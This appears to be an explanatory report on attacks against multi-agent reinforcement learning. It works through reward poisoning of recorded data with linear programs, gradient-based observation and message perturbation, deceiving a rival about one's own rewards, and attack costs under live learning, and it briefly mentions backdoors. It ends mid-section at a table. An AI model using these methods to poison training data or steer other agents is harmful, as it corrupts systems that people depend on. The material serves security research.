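# Reward, observation and message tampering in multi-agent reinforcement learning

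## What are learning agents in a shared environment, and which of their signals can be altered?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or agent, observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores. Researchers have tried the method on autonomous driving, cooperative robotics, economic policy and video games. An agent usually cannot independently check its score, its sensor readings or the messages it receives from other agents, so anyone who can alter these signals can change what the agents learn or how they behave after learning ends.

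Altering scores is called "reward poisoning" in the technical literature or, more plainly, "reward tampering". AI safety researchers also use "reward tampering" for an agent interfering with its own reward, but in this report the tamperer is always an attacker.

### Two robots at a crossing

Two delivery robots approach a narrow crossing from different streets. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including where both robots are, how fast they are moving and what they carry. Each robot gets only part of this information as an *observation*, such as its own position and camera image, and a parked van may hide the other robot. Each then picks an *action* (go or wait), and the environment returns a *reward*, for example 5 points for crossing promptly and minus 10 for a collision. A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action.

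Memory helps when an agent observes only part of its environment. A robot that saw another robot pass behind a van a second ago should not treat the street as empty. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) defines an agent's policy over its whole history of actions and observations, and warns that a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the full history. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent.

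A reward covers a single step. The *value* of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from now on if it follows that policy, often with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The *Q-value* of an action is the total the agent can expect if it takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. A robot with correct Q-values for the best policy would only have to take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates them from experience, and after each step it corrects the old estimate:

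Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a robot's estimates at the crossing are 2 for going and 3 for waiting. It tries going anyway, earns 5, and arrives in a state where its best estimate is 4. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate for going is 2 + 0.5 × (5 + 3.6 − 2) = 5.3, so the robot now prefers to go. If an attacker had replaced the 5 with −5, the new estimate would have been 0.3, and the robot would still have preferred to wait. Because the update for one state uses the estimates for the state after it, a false reward at the crossing also gradually distorts the estimates for the streets that lead there.

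A table of Q-values suits only toy problems. By Amato's formula for the number of deterministic policies, two robots that each have two actions, two possible observations and three steps have 128 policies each and 16,384 as a pair. With five steps, the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Practical systems therefore approximate the policy or the Q-values with a neural network, which means attackers can also target the network's inputs.

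### Two learners make a game

The standard model of several agents in a changing state is the Markov game. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, H, μ):

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of joint actions, each of which lists one action per agent.
- P gives the probability of every possible next state, given the current state and the joint action.
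- R gives each agent's average reward for a state and a joint action.
- H is the number of periods.
- μ is the probability distribution of the starting state.

Both P and R depend on the joint action, which is why no robot's reward is its own affair. The Q-value carries over with that change. In the last period, agent i's Q-value is simply its reward. In every earlier period it is

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)

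where a is now the joint action, the sum runs over the possible next states, and Vᵢ(s′) is what agent i can expect from the next period onwards if everyone follows the joint policy.

With one state and one period the game shrinks to a payoff table. For the robots it might look like this, with robot 1's reward first in each cell:

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | −10, −10 | 5, 2 |
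| **Robot 1 waits** | 2, 5 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Leaving randomised play aside, this table has two equilibria, and in each of them one robot goes while the other waits. If robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, robot 1 would earn 0 instead of 5 by switching to waiting, and robot 2 would lose 10 instead of earning 2 by switching to going. The table does not determine which robot goes first, and two robots that have each learned a different equilibrium will crash or stand still. The game has no dominant strategy, which is an action that is best for an agent whatever the others do.

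Changing the two zeros to sixes makes waiting the dominant action for both robots. If the other robot goes, waiting earns 2 and going earns −10. If the other robot waits, waiting earns 6 and going earns 5. Both robots therefore wait, and traffic stops, although only one cell has changed.

An attacker who wants a particular outcome has good reason to make the actions that lead to it dominant. A Nash equilibrium holds only while each agent expects the others to play their part, and a game may have several. Wu and colleagues use a strict dominant-strategy equilibrium, in which each agent's prescribed action beats every alternative by at least a small margin ι, in every state and period and whatever the others do. A game has at most one such joint policy. To expect the agents to adopt it, the attacker needs only a mild assumption about them, little more than that they avoid actions that are worse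 in every case.

The rewards also determine whether the agents are partners or rivals. In a cooperative setting every agent receives the same reward, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) expresses as r(s, a, i) = r(s, a, j) for any two agents i and j. The crossing is not cooperative in this sense, because whoever goes first earns more. Competitive settings include zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is another's loss. Some settings mix cooperation and competition. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on trained agents, gives the example of two opposing teams, where team-mates share a reward and the teams compete for it. Amato models cooperative agents with partial observations as a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), which adds a set of possible observations for each agent and keeps one reward for all. An attacker who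 falsifies a shared reward at its source can therefore affect every learner.

### Where the learning happens

Agents can learn live, from rewards that arrive as they act, or offline, from a record of earlier play. Wu and colleagues describe an offline dataset of K episodes, each H periods long, that lists the state, the joint action and the rewards at every period. The agents cannot interact with the environment further. An agent might have access to the whole record, to only its own actions and rewards, or to everyone's actions but only its own rewards. An attacker can study and edit a record at leisure before any agent reads it, but with live rewards must act step by step on agents whose behaviour changes in response.

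Amato sorts the methods by how much the agents share. With central training and central execution, one controller receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's actions. This requires fast, reliable communication and scales badly, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the most common arrangement, agents train centrally, often in a simulator where the algorithm may use the full state, and then each acts on its own local history. Fully decentralised agents have no central phase and learn separately while they act.

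When robots learn separately, robot 2 is part of robot 1's environment, which changes whenever robot 2 updates its policy. Standen and colleagues point out in their survey that this breaks a condition that convergence proofs rely on, although independent Q-learning has worked well in a range of environments. The conference tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (Radanović, Singla and colleagues, 2022) draws the second agent inside the "effective environment" of the first. Tampering with one agent can harm another that the attacker never touched, because changing robot 2's behaviour changes the states, transitions and rewards that robot 1 faces.

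Agents that act separately may still learn to exchange messages. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) contrasts two ways of learning to do this. In RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), an agent picks a message from a fixed list once between time steps, much as it picks an action. In CommNet, a communication network for cooperating agents, the agents exchange continuous values in several rounds within one time step. In both cases, the messages become part of the receiver's observation, along with data from its own sensors.

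### One step of the loop, and the ways in

The entry points are easiest to find by following the two robots through a single step.

1. **Observation.** Each robot's sensors deliver a reading. An attacker who alters it, by hacking the sensor or changing something in view, commits observation tampering. Altering the reading leaves the true state as it was, so a robot may act on an empty crossing that is not empty.
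2. **Message.** Robot 2 announces that it is about to cross. An attacker on the network can intercept the message and change it, or drop it. An attacker who can only send may forge a new one. The survey by Standen and colleagues keeps alteration and forgery apart, on the ground that an altered message still comes from a trusted sender.
3. **Action.** Robot 1's policy outputs "wait", and an attacker with access to the motor controls turns this into "go". Such an attack bypasses the policy completely.
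4. **Transition.** The environment moves to a new state that depends on both actions. A hostile participant needs no access to anyone's signals at this point: by legal moves alone it can steer the victim into situations that the victim's policy handles badly.
5. **Reward and update.** Each robot receives its reward and, if it is still learning, corrects its estimates. Reward tampering happens here.

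The effect of tampering depends on when it happens. A false reward has no effect on an agent whose policy is fixed, because such an agent no longer uses rewards. A false observation or message changes the agent's next action during both training and execution, and during training it also adds a false experience to the data the agent learns from.

The Markov game defined above cannot represent most of these attacks. It can include a hostile participant as another player with its own reward, but it has no way to give an agent an observation that differs from the one the environment produced. The 2023 survey therefore extends the model for games with partial observations. For each agent i, it adds a function vᵢ that turns the true observation into a false one, along with three parameters: the largest change the attacker may make to any single entry, the set of entries the attacker can alter,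 and the tempo, which determines the states in which the attack takes place. These parameters are worth checking whenever a paper reports a successful attack, because success shows very little if the attacker could change everything at every step.

### How a small change to an input does harm

Random noise usually has little effect on a neural network's output because its effects mostly cancel. Attackers instead use the gradient, which lists how much the network's loss (its measure of error) would rise or fall if each input number rose slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every input number by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the change to the input x is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss. They explain that the method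 works because these small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by ε × m × n, which can be large when n is large even if each change is too small to notice. For a picture of 28,224 numbers and an average weight of 0.1, a change of 0.001 per number moves the output by about 2.8. The method treats the network as if it were linear and takes one step. Projected gradient descent repeats the step, computing a new gradient each time and pulling the result back whenever it exceeds the permitted size. This lets it correct for the network's curvature but requires more computation.

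Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the method from image classifiers to trained agents. Agents have no correct label to attack, so they treated the action the agent already preferred as correct and changed the input to make that action less probable. They tested four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is stored with the usual 8 bits per pixel, so this attacker has to alter the numbers after the camera has digitised them, just before they enter the network. Huang and colleagues also varied how the attacker could distribute the changes across pixels. Under the same limit ε, making large changes to a few pixels did the most damage, but such changes are easier to see.

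An attack can change an agent's action without making the system perform worse. Standen and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments on messages, therefore distinguish an attack's success (the victim acts differently) from its impact (the system performs worse). A well-trained agent has often learned several good ways to reach its goal, so an attack may only make it switch from one good action to another. To have an impact, the attacker has to make the agent choose a bad action, which is often harder.

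### Who the attackers are

The 2023 survey by Standen and colleagues classifies attacks by means, knowledge and aim. A white-box attacker knows the victim's network and can compute its gradients directly. Black-box attackers don't know the network, but how much else they know varies considerably. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the black-box attacker could use the game simulator to train its own policy, and it computed the harmful changes on that substitute. These changes often worked on the real victim too. They were less effective the less the attacker knew, but in most games they still did significant damage even when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. The survey also includes attackers who use no information about the victim and only make changes such as rotating its camera image or swapping the colours.

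An attacker may want any change in behaviour, one specific action, a specific state of the environment, or a change in an agent's reward. The survey calls the last aim "reward-based", which is easy to confuse with reward tampering. The term means that the attacker wants the victim to get a low reward, typically through false observations.

The survey covers only attacks during execution, so the training-time entries below come from other sources. Wu and colleagues study an outsider who edits the rewards of all the learners at once, and contrast this with earlier work in which the attacker controls one of the players. Radanović and colleagues make the same distinction between manipulating an interaction and taking part in it. They also list two dangers that start in training: Byzantine agents, which are dishonest participants in distributed learning, and backdoors, which are behaviours hidden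 in a trained policy until a trigger appears.

| Timing | Position | Knowledge | What the attacker does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Outsider | The recorded data, but not the learners' algorithm | Rewrites rewards before the agents read them | Wu and colleagues |
| Training | Participant | Varies | Sends false results to the other learners | Radanović and colleagues |
| Training, with the harm at execution | Shapes the victim's training, then plays against it | Control over what the victim learns from | Plants a backdoor and later triggers it | Radanović and colleagues |
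| Execution | Outsider | White-box | Computes small changes to observations or messages from the victim's gradient | Huang and colleagues; Standen and colleagues (2026) |
| Execution | Outsider | Black-box | Computes the changes on a substitute policy | Huang and colleagues |
| Execution | Outsider | None | Rotates or recolours the victim's image | Standen and colleagues (2023) |
| Execution | Participant | White-box or black-box | Makes legal moves that exploit gaps in the victim's policy | Standen and colleagues (2023) |
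| Execution | Participant | Black-box | Sends forged messages | Standen and colleagues (2023) |

Research has covered these rows very unevenly. Most of the 57 papers in the survey's final set concern a single agent. Only two study altering messages between agents, and another two study forging them. The survey rates legal moves by an opponent as the most feasible attack but also the least effective. This judgement calls for caution, because the survey leaves measuring the impact of different attacks to future work. Perception-level attacks, which make small changes to one agent's sensor input so that its network misreads the scene, had received far more study than attacks that exploit how several learners depend on one another.

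## How can an attacker who edits recorded rewards choose what the agents learn?

An attacker who edits a record of past play before the agents learn from it can often make them adopt any joint policy the attacker chooses. In the method Wu and colleagues developed in 2023, the attacker picks a target policy, which need not be an equilibrium of the real game. The attacker then finds the smallest change to the recorded rewards that makes the target a strict dominant-strategy equilibrium of the game the agents will infer, leaving the recorded states and actions unchanged.

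### The attacker's problem in a one-shot game

The simplest case has one state and one period. The record lists K plays, each with a joint action and one reward per agent, and the agents estimate the payoff of a joint action by averaging the rewards recorded for it. Write r for an original reward, r† for its edited version, and R†ᵢ(a) for agent i's average edited reward under the joint action a. The attacker has to

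minimise Σ |r† − r|, summed over every recorded reward of every agent,

subject to two conditions:

- R†ᵢ(tᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ R†ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι, where tᵢ is agent i's target action, aᵢ is any other action of agent i, and a₋ᵢ is any combination of actions by the other agents.
- Every edited reward lies between −b and b, the range that the agents know to be possible.

This is a linear program, meaning it minimises a linear function under linear inequalities, and standard software solves such problems quickly and exactly. The averages are linear in the rewards because editing rewards does not change how many records each joint action has. The absolute values are not linear, but a standard substitution replaces each |r† − r| with a new variable that must be at least r† − r and at least r − r†, and minimises the sum of the new variables. A solution exists whenever ι is at most 2b, because the attacker can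 set rewards to b for target actions and −b for all others.

Agent i's inequalities contain only agent i's rewards. The attack can therefore mislead an agent that sees everyone's actions but only its own rewards, so keeping the agents' rewards private from one another does not protect them.

### A game with four payoffs

Wu and colleagues give a small example, with agent 1's payoff first in each cell:

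| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is already dominant for both agents. It gives agent 1 a payoff of 3 instead of 2 if agent 2 chooses action 1, and 1 instead of 0 if agent 2 chooses action 2. The same is true for agent 2 with the roles reversed, so an attacker whose target is (1, 1) doesn't need to change any recorded rewards.

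Attacking each agent separately, with a method built for single learners, can require changing rewards even here, where the target policy is already dominant. Such a method ignores what the other agent did, so agent 1's data reduces to 3s and 1s for action 1 and 2s and 0s for action 2. Which action looks better then depends on how often each number occurs. Suppose the record holds 10 plays each of (1, 1) and (2, 2), and 90 each of (1, 2) and (2, 1). Action 1 then averages 1.2 for each agent and action 2 averages 1.8. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker has to shift one action's average by 0.7 over its 100 records for each agent, which is a total change of 140 to the recorded rewards.

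Now let the target be (2, 2), with 100 records of each joint action, a margin of 0.1 and no allowance for estimation uncertainty. Agent 1 currently prefers action 1 by 1 point whatever agent 2 does, so the attacker must close a gap of 1.1 in each column. Agent 2 has the same two gaps. Closing one gap means moving one average by 1.1 across 100 records, which costs 110, and the four together cost 440. One way to do it is to raise the payoffs of action 2:

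| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 3.1 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | 3.1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |

The edited game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents can see from the record that (1, 1) would give them 3 each, but each does better with action 2 whatever the other does. They settle on (2, 2) and expect 1.1 each. In the real game, they get 0 each from (2, 2) and would have got 3 each from (1, 1).

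### Uncertain learners and longer games

Offline algorithms usually put a confidence interval around each average reward they estimate from the records. The interval's half-width, ρ, shrinks roughly as 1/√N with the number of records N. Pessimistic learners plan with the lower end of the interval and optimistic ones with the upper end. The attacker does not know which algorithm the agents use, so Wu and colleagues make the target action dominant in every game whose rewards fall within the intervals. This requires the lower end for the target action to exceed the upper end for each alternative by ι.

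In the example, each gap grows from 1.1 to 1.1 + 2ρ. Suppose rewards can range from −4 to 4 and the agents use 95% Hoeffding confidence intervals. With 100 records per joint action, ρ is about 1.67, so each gap is about 4.45 and the attacker has to change the recorded rewards by a total of about 1,780 instead of 440. With 10,000 records per joint action, ρ falls to about 0.17 and each gap to about 1.43, but the attacker has to edit a hundred times as many records, so the total change rises to about 57,400.

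Over several periods, an agent compares Q-values, which include future rewards, and uncertainty about the future adds to uncertainty about the present. The attacker works backwards:

1. In the last period, the bounds on each Q-value are the ends of the reward interval.
2. One period earlier, the lower bound is the lowest plausible reward plus the lowest plausible expectation of the next period's lower bounds, on the assumption that everyone follows the target policy from then on. The upper bound takes the highest values instead.
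3. The attacker repeats this back to the first period, and requires at every state and period that the target action's lower bound beat every alternative's upper bound by ι.

Finding the worst plausible transition probabilities is a small linear program inside the large one. The attacker can keep the whole problem a single linear program by replacing the small one with its dual, an equivalent program that maximizes instead of minimizing.

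Wu and colleagues prove that a solution exists if ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ for every state, period and joint action. Here ι is the margin, b is the bound on the size of rewards, H is the number of periods, and ρ is the half-width of the confidence interval for the reward, which shrinks as the record grows. With 10 periods, 20 states, two agents with two actions each, rewards between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the condition requires about 1,300 records of every joint action in every state and period. That is roughly 104,000 episodes even if the plays are spread perfectly evenly. A smaller record may be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

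The attack also requires full coverage, meaning that every joint action occurs at least once in every state and period. If (1, 1) never occurs in the example's record, the attacker has no reward there to edit, and an optimistic agent may assume that (1, 1) pays the maximum b. The attacker then can't make action 2 better by a margin, because no reward can exceed b. Wu and colleagues prove that a single missing entry can make the attack impossible against some learners. Full coverage is hard to get in practice because people who collect data tend to avoid disasters, so the two robots at the crossing would have few recorded cases of both going at once.

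### What the attack costs

For a single period, the cost depends on what Wu and colleagues call dominance gaps. For agent i and a given combination of the others' actions, the gap is

d = max(0, U − L + ι)

where U is the highest upper estimate among the agent's alternatives to the target action, and L is the lower estimate for the target action. Let Δ be the sum of the gaps over all agents, states and combinations, plus a small correction for cases where raising the target's reward would exceed the limit b. The minimum cost then lies between N_min × Δ and N_max × Δ, where N_min and N_max are the smallest and largest numbers of records for any entry. In the four-payoff example both are 100 and Δ is 4.4, so the two bounds meet at 440. If the counts differ, the attacker saves by editing thinly recorded entries, where a few changed rewards move the average a long way.

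Attacking a game with several periods requires at least as much total change to the rewards as attacking its last period alone. It requires at most the sum of the changes needed for each period separately, plus terms that grow with the length of the game and the agents' uncertainty. If the record contains so little information about transitions that the agents must consider it possible that every action leads to every state with equal probability, the attack requires at least the full sum. Edits to later rewards then cannot steer earlier choices, because every action might lead to the same future, so the attacker has to change the rewards in each period separately.

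Some records are extremely expensive to poison. Wu and colleagues construct one in which every target action pays −b and every other action pays b, and show that the cost is at least

N_min × H × |S| × n × Aⁿ⁻¹ × (2b + 2ρ + ι)

for n agents with A actions each and |S| states. With 10 agents and 5 actions, each agent faces 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations of the others' actions, which makes about 19.5 million gaps. With rewards between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1, one state, one period, one record per joint action and no allowance for uncertainty, the attack costs at least 41 million.

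Large teams are not necessarily safe. The bound holds only for some records, and if the target is already dominant, the attacker doesn't need to change any rewards, however many agents there are. The total change required grows exponentially with the number of agents mostly because the record does. Full coverage for 10 agents takes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions with 10 rewards each, so the bound of 41 million comes to 0.42 per recorded reward, the same as with two agents. Incomplete coverage is probably a larger obstacle for the attacker, since a real record of ten agents will miss most of those 9.8 million combinations.

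### Settling for a Nash equilibrium

Dominance requires many inequalities because the target action has to be better than every alternative, whatever the other agents do. In the game with 10 agents and 5 actions, that takes about 78 million inequalities. A strict Nash equilibrium takes 40, because each agent only has to prefer its target action to four alternatives while the others play theirs. But a game may have several equilibria, as the crossing game does, so an attacker who made the target actions an equilibrium could not be sure that the agents would learn to play it.

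Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, avoid the problem by restricting themselves to two-player zero-sum games. There, all equilibria have the same value, and a player can exchange its part in one for its part in another without loss. In a strict equilibrium any such exchange would cost the player something, so no second equilibrium can exist. If R is the row player's payoff and (t₁, t₂) is the target, the attacker needs

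R(a₁, t₂) + ι ≤ R(t₁, t₂) ≤ R(t₁, a₂) − ι

for every other action a₁ of the row player and a₂ of the column player. These inequalities involve only the row and the column that pass through the target. With 20 actions each, that is 39 entries out of 400, and the record needs to cover only those.

Suppose a record of rock-paper-scissors has five plays, one for each entry in the rock row and the rock column, and the attacker wants both players to choose rock. The attacker changes the row player's result for rock against paper from −1 to 0.01, and for paper against rock from 1 to −0.01. These changes total 2.02 and make rock each player's only best reply to rock. Setting the results of all deviations from rock to the extreme values −1 and 1 would also work, but the changes would total 4. The dominant-strategy attack is impossible here because four entries are missing. Against each other, the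 players do no worse than at the real equilibrium, since both give 0, but each would lose every round to an outsider who plays paper.

Wu and colleagues also compared their attack with the dominant-strategy attack on random data for matching pennies, a two-action zero-sum game, with heads for both players as the target. With 100 records per entry, their attack changed the rewards by a total of 99.47 on average, and the dominant-strategy attack by 198.38. Part of this difference may come from how the changes are counted. On the average payoffs, raising only the (heads, tails) entry by slightly more than 1 already makes heads dominant for both players. This requires a total change of about 100 if each zero-sum payoff counts once, or about 200 if the changes to the two players' rewards count separately. The weaker coverage requirement looks like a more solid advantage of their attack than the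 smaller total change.

As before, the attacker must allow for what the learners might infer. Wu and colleagues define a box containing all the Q-values that the agents could plausibly estimate from the edited record, and use a linear program to choose edits that make the target the only equilibrium for every set of Q-values in the box. The target cannot involve randomised play, because small changes in the payoffs shift the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium, so the games in the box cannot all have the same mixed equilibrium.

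### Changing the game itself

Mixed targets become possible when the players receive exact payoffs instead of having to estimate them. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, again for two-player zero-sum games. An attacker or a well-meaning designer changes the payoffs to set both the equilibrium and the game's value, which is the row player's expected payoff. A mixed target may suit an attacker better than a pure one, because most games have mixed equilibria and players may grow suspicious of a game that suddenly has a pure solution.

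A pair of mixed strategies is the only equilibrium when three conditions hold. Every action a player uses must yield the same expected payoff against the opponent's mix, and every unused action must yield strictly less. A matrix built from the payoffs of the used actions must be invertible, so that no other mix solves the equations that make those payoffs equal. Wu and colleagues show that some payoff table meets these conditions exactly when both players mix over the same number of actions and the desired value lies strictly inside the possible range.

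The first two conditions are linear once the target is fixed and a small margin is set for the unused actions, but the invertibility condition is not. The algorithm first solves the problem without the invertibility condition, then adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only equilibrium is the target and whose value is 0. This does not change the equilibrium or value, and it makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. Under the usual cost measure, the attack's cost exceeds the minimum by an amount at most proportional to the margins. The algorithm took about 10 seconds on a laptop for a game with 512 actions per player.

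In a simplified version of Morra, a finger-guessing game, the row player expects to lose 1/12 per round. Changing three payoffs by a total of about 0.32 makes the game fair without changing how anyone should play. In a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors, the correct strategy uses three actions with probability 1/9 each and two with probability 1/3 each. Changing two payoffs by a total of 4 makes playing all five equally often the correct strategy.

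These costs are for rewriting a payoff table once. A designer could instead pay the difference each time the players reach a changed entry, in which case entries that nobody reaches cost nothing. If the target is a pure strategy profile, the designer can leave its payoff unchanged and alter only what players would get by deviating, so the running cost is zero once the players have settled on the target.

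Wu and colleagues left open what happens when payoffs can take only certain values, such as −1, 0 and 1 for a loss, a draw and a win. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) studies this case in two-player zero-sum games and general games with any number of players. The altered game must have exactly one solution, in which no player randomises, and the person changing the game weighs the value of that outcome against the cost of installing it.

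### Misleading a rival about one's own rewards

An agent may know its own rewards too well for anyone to falsify them. It knows much less about what its rival wants. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, study a two-player game in which the attacker is one of the players and lies only about the attacker's own rewards. Their example, with the victim's payoff first, is this:

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
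|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays U** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Victim plays D** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

A victim who knows this table expects the attacker to play L, because L never gives the attacker less than R and sometimes gives more. The victim therefore plays D and earns 1, while the attacker earns 0. The attacker is indifferent once the victim plays D, so the game has other equilibria, but the attacker earns 0 in all of them. Now suppose the attacker convinces the victim that R always gives the attacker a small reward and L gives none. The victim then expects R and plays U. The attacker plays L and earns 5, while the victim earns 0.

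To find the best lie of this kind, the attacker takes each of its own possible actions in turn and works out how the victim would respond if it expected that action, then what the attacker could earn against that response in the worst case. For longer games, the procedure works backwards from the last period, and its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The search is short because it considers only lies that give the attacker a dominant strategy, so it may miss a better lie outside this class.

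The victim can assume nothing about the attacker and choose the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. In the example, it plays U and D with equal probability, which secures 0.5 whatever the attacker does. The attacker then plays L and earns 2.5 on average. The victim avoids the worst outcome but earns half of what it would have earned with honest information, and the attacker still does better than it would have by being honest. McMahan and colleagues assume that the victim bases its beliefs only on the claimed rewards. A victim that watched the attacker choose L round after round would have good reason to stop believing the claim.

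### How much access, and how rational the agents?

The attacks on recorded data assume that the attacker can read the whole record and change any reward in it. The total change understates the importance of read access and overstates the importance of write access. In the four-payoff game with target (2, 2), suppose rewards can range from −10 to 10. The attacker can lower both agents' rewards in 9 of the 100 records of (1, 1) and raise both agents' rewards to 10 in 11 of the 100 records of (2, 2). The total change is still 440, but the attacker edits only 20 of the 400 records. The sum of absolute changes does not distinguish many small edits from a few large ones.

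A few large edits are easier to find, however. These 20 records would not affect a learner that used the median reward for each joint action instead of the average. In 2023, Wu and colleagues knew of no defence against reward poisoning in offline multi-agent reinforcement learning. They encouraged research on one and suggested robust statistics as a possible approach. Learners designed for corrupted data have since become a separate research area.

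Research on single learners has studied weaker attackers in more depth. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a malicious data provider who can poison only part of a shared dataset and tries to alter a small share of the records by small amounts. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a rule for dividing a limited amount of change among records, which concentrates it where the learner's estimate needs the largest correction. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack by Xu and colleagues that treats the learner as a black box and makes good strategies in a dataset look bad and bad ones look good. These methods make partial access a realistic threat, but they aim to degrade one agent's policy.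 Steering several agents to a chosen equilibrium is harder because the attacker has to get every relevant comparison right for each agent.

The rationality assumption is that each agent pursues its own reward and does not take an action that is worse for it in every case. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a team trained to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards would choose (1, 1), which totals 6 points, over (2, 2), which totals 2.2. To fool that team by a margin of 0.1, the attacker would have to spend 610 instead of 440. An attacker who does not know whether the agents learn as individuals or as a team therefore cannot rely on dominance alone.

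Rationality also requires agents to solve the inferred game correctly. The guarantees cover games with finitely many states and actions, in which a learner can keep a separate estimate for every entry. A neural network generalises across entries, so editing one may change its estimates for others, which the linear program does not model. The experiments on faked equilibria and modified games measure the size of the edits and the time needed to compute them. They do not train agents on the edited rewards, so they do not test how often a deep learner would reach the target.

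## How much must an attacker change when agents learn from live rewards?

When agents learn from rewards as they arrive, an attacker can often steer them while altering a shrinking share of those rewards. The attacker falsifies rewards only when the agents do something other than what it wants, which happens less often as they learn. The share does not shrink in this way for an attacker who edits a recorded dataset, as in the work of Wu and colleagues, because the dataset does not change as the agents learn. In some games it does not shrink with live rewards either, and the attacker has to keep altering them for as long as the agents learn.

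### Cost, loss and sublinear growth

Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, place the attacker between the agents and the environment. It sees every state, action and reward. It can replace an agent's action before the environment receives it and change a reward before the agent receives it. The agents play K episodes of H steps each, so the number of steps is T = K × H. Over those steps:

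- The attack cost is the total absolute change to all rewards, plus 1 for every action the attacker replaces.
- The attack loss is the number of times an agent chooses something other than its target action.

Liu and Lai call an attack efficient and successful if both quantities are sublinear, meaning they grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. A cost of √T is 100 after 10,000 steps (1% of T) and 1,000 after a million (0.1%). A linear cost of 0.01 per step is also 100 after 10,000 steps, but it reaches 10,000 after a million. Sublinearity limits the cost only in the long run. For example, 500√T is sublinear but exceeds T until step 250,000.

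These guarantees assume no-regret learners. An agent's regret is the difference between what the best fixed policy would have earned against the others' actual behaviour and what the agent earned. A no-regret learner's total regret grows sublinearly, often as √T. If every departure from the target lowers an agent's reward by at least some fixed margin, a no-regret learner can't depart often, because each departure adds to its regret.

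### Redesigning a repeated game

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) applies this idea to a one-shot game that the players repeat T times. A designer knows the true payoffs and may announce different ones before each round. The designer could be an attacker or someone who wants to help, for example by getting everyone to volunteer in a game that rewards free-riding.

Take the two robots at the crossing again, and suppose the attacker wants both to wait, which really pays them 0 each. The method keeps the payoffs for the target and rebuilds the rest of the table around them:

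| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Waiting now beats going by 2 points whatever the other robot does, and the attacker changes nothing in rounds when both wait. If each robot's expected regret after 10,000 rounds is 200 points, it has gone in at most 100 rounds on average. Even if the robots always went at the same time, which really loses them 10 points each, the expected total change would be at most 100 × 20 = 2,000 points. If regret grows as √T, this limit rises to 20,000 points after a million rounds, so the limit on the average change falls from 0.2 points per round to 0.02.

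This requires that rewards can go both above and below the target's payoff. If waiting already gave the lowest possible reward, the attacker could not make going look worse. Ma and colleagues handle this case by starting with a game in which the target is clearly the best choice and slowly blending it into one where every cell gives the target's true payoff. The target's advantage shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that its running total grows faster than the players' regret. If regret grows as √T over T rounds, the advantage can shrink as t^(−1/4). The total change to the rewards then grows as T^(3/4). Leaving out constant factors, that is 10% of the number of rounds when T is 10,000 and about 3% when T is a million.

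### Games in which one kind of tampering is not enough

In a Markov game an action also affects which state comes next, and this can defeat an attacker who alters only rewards. Liu and Lai prove it with a game of two steps and two agents who always receive the same reward:

| State | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁ (first step)** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **s₂ (second step)** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
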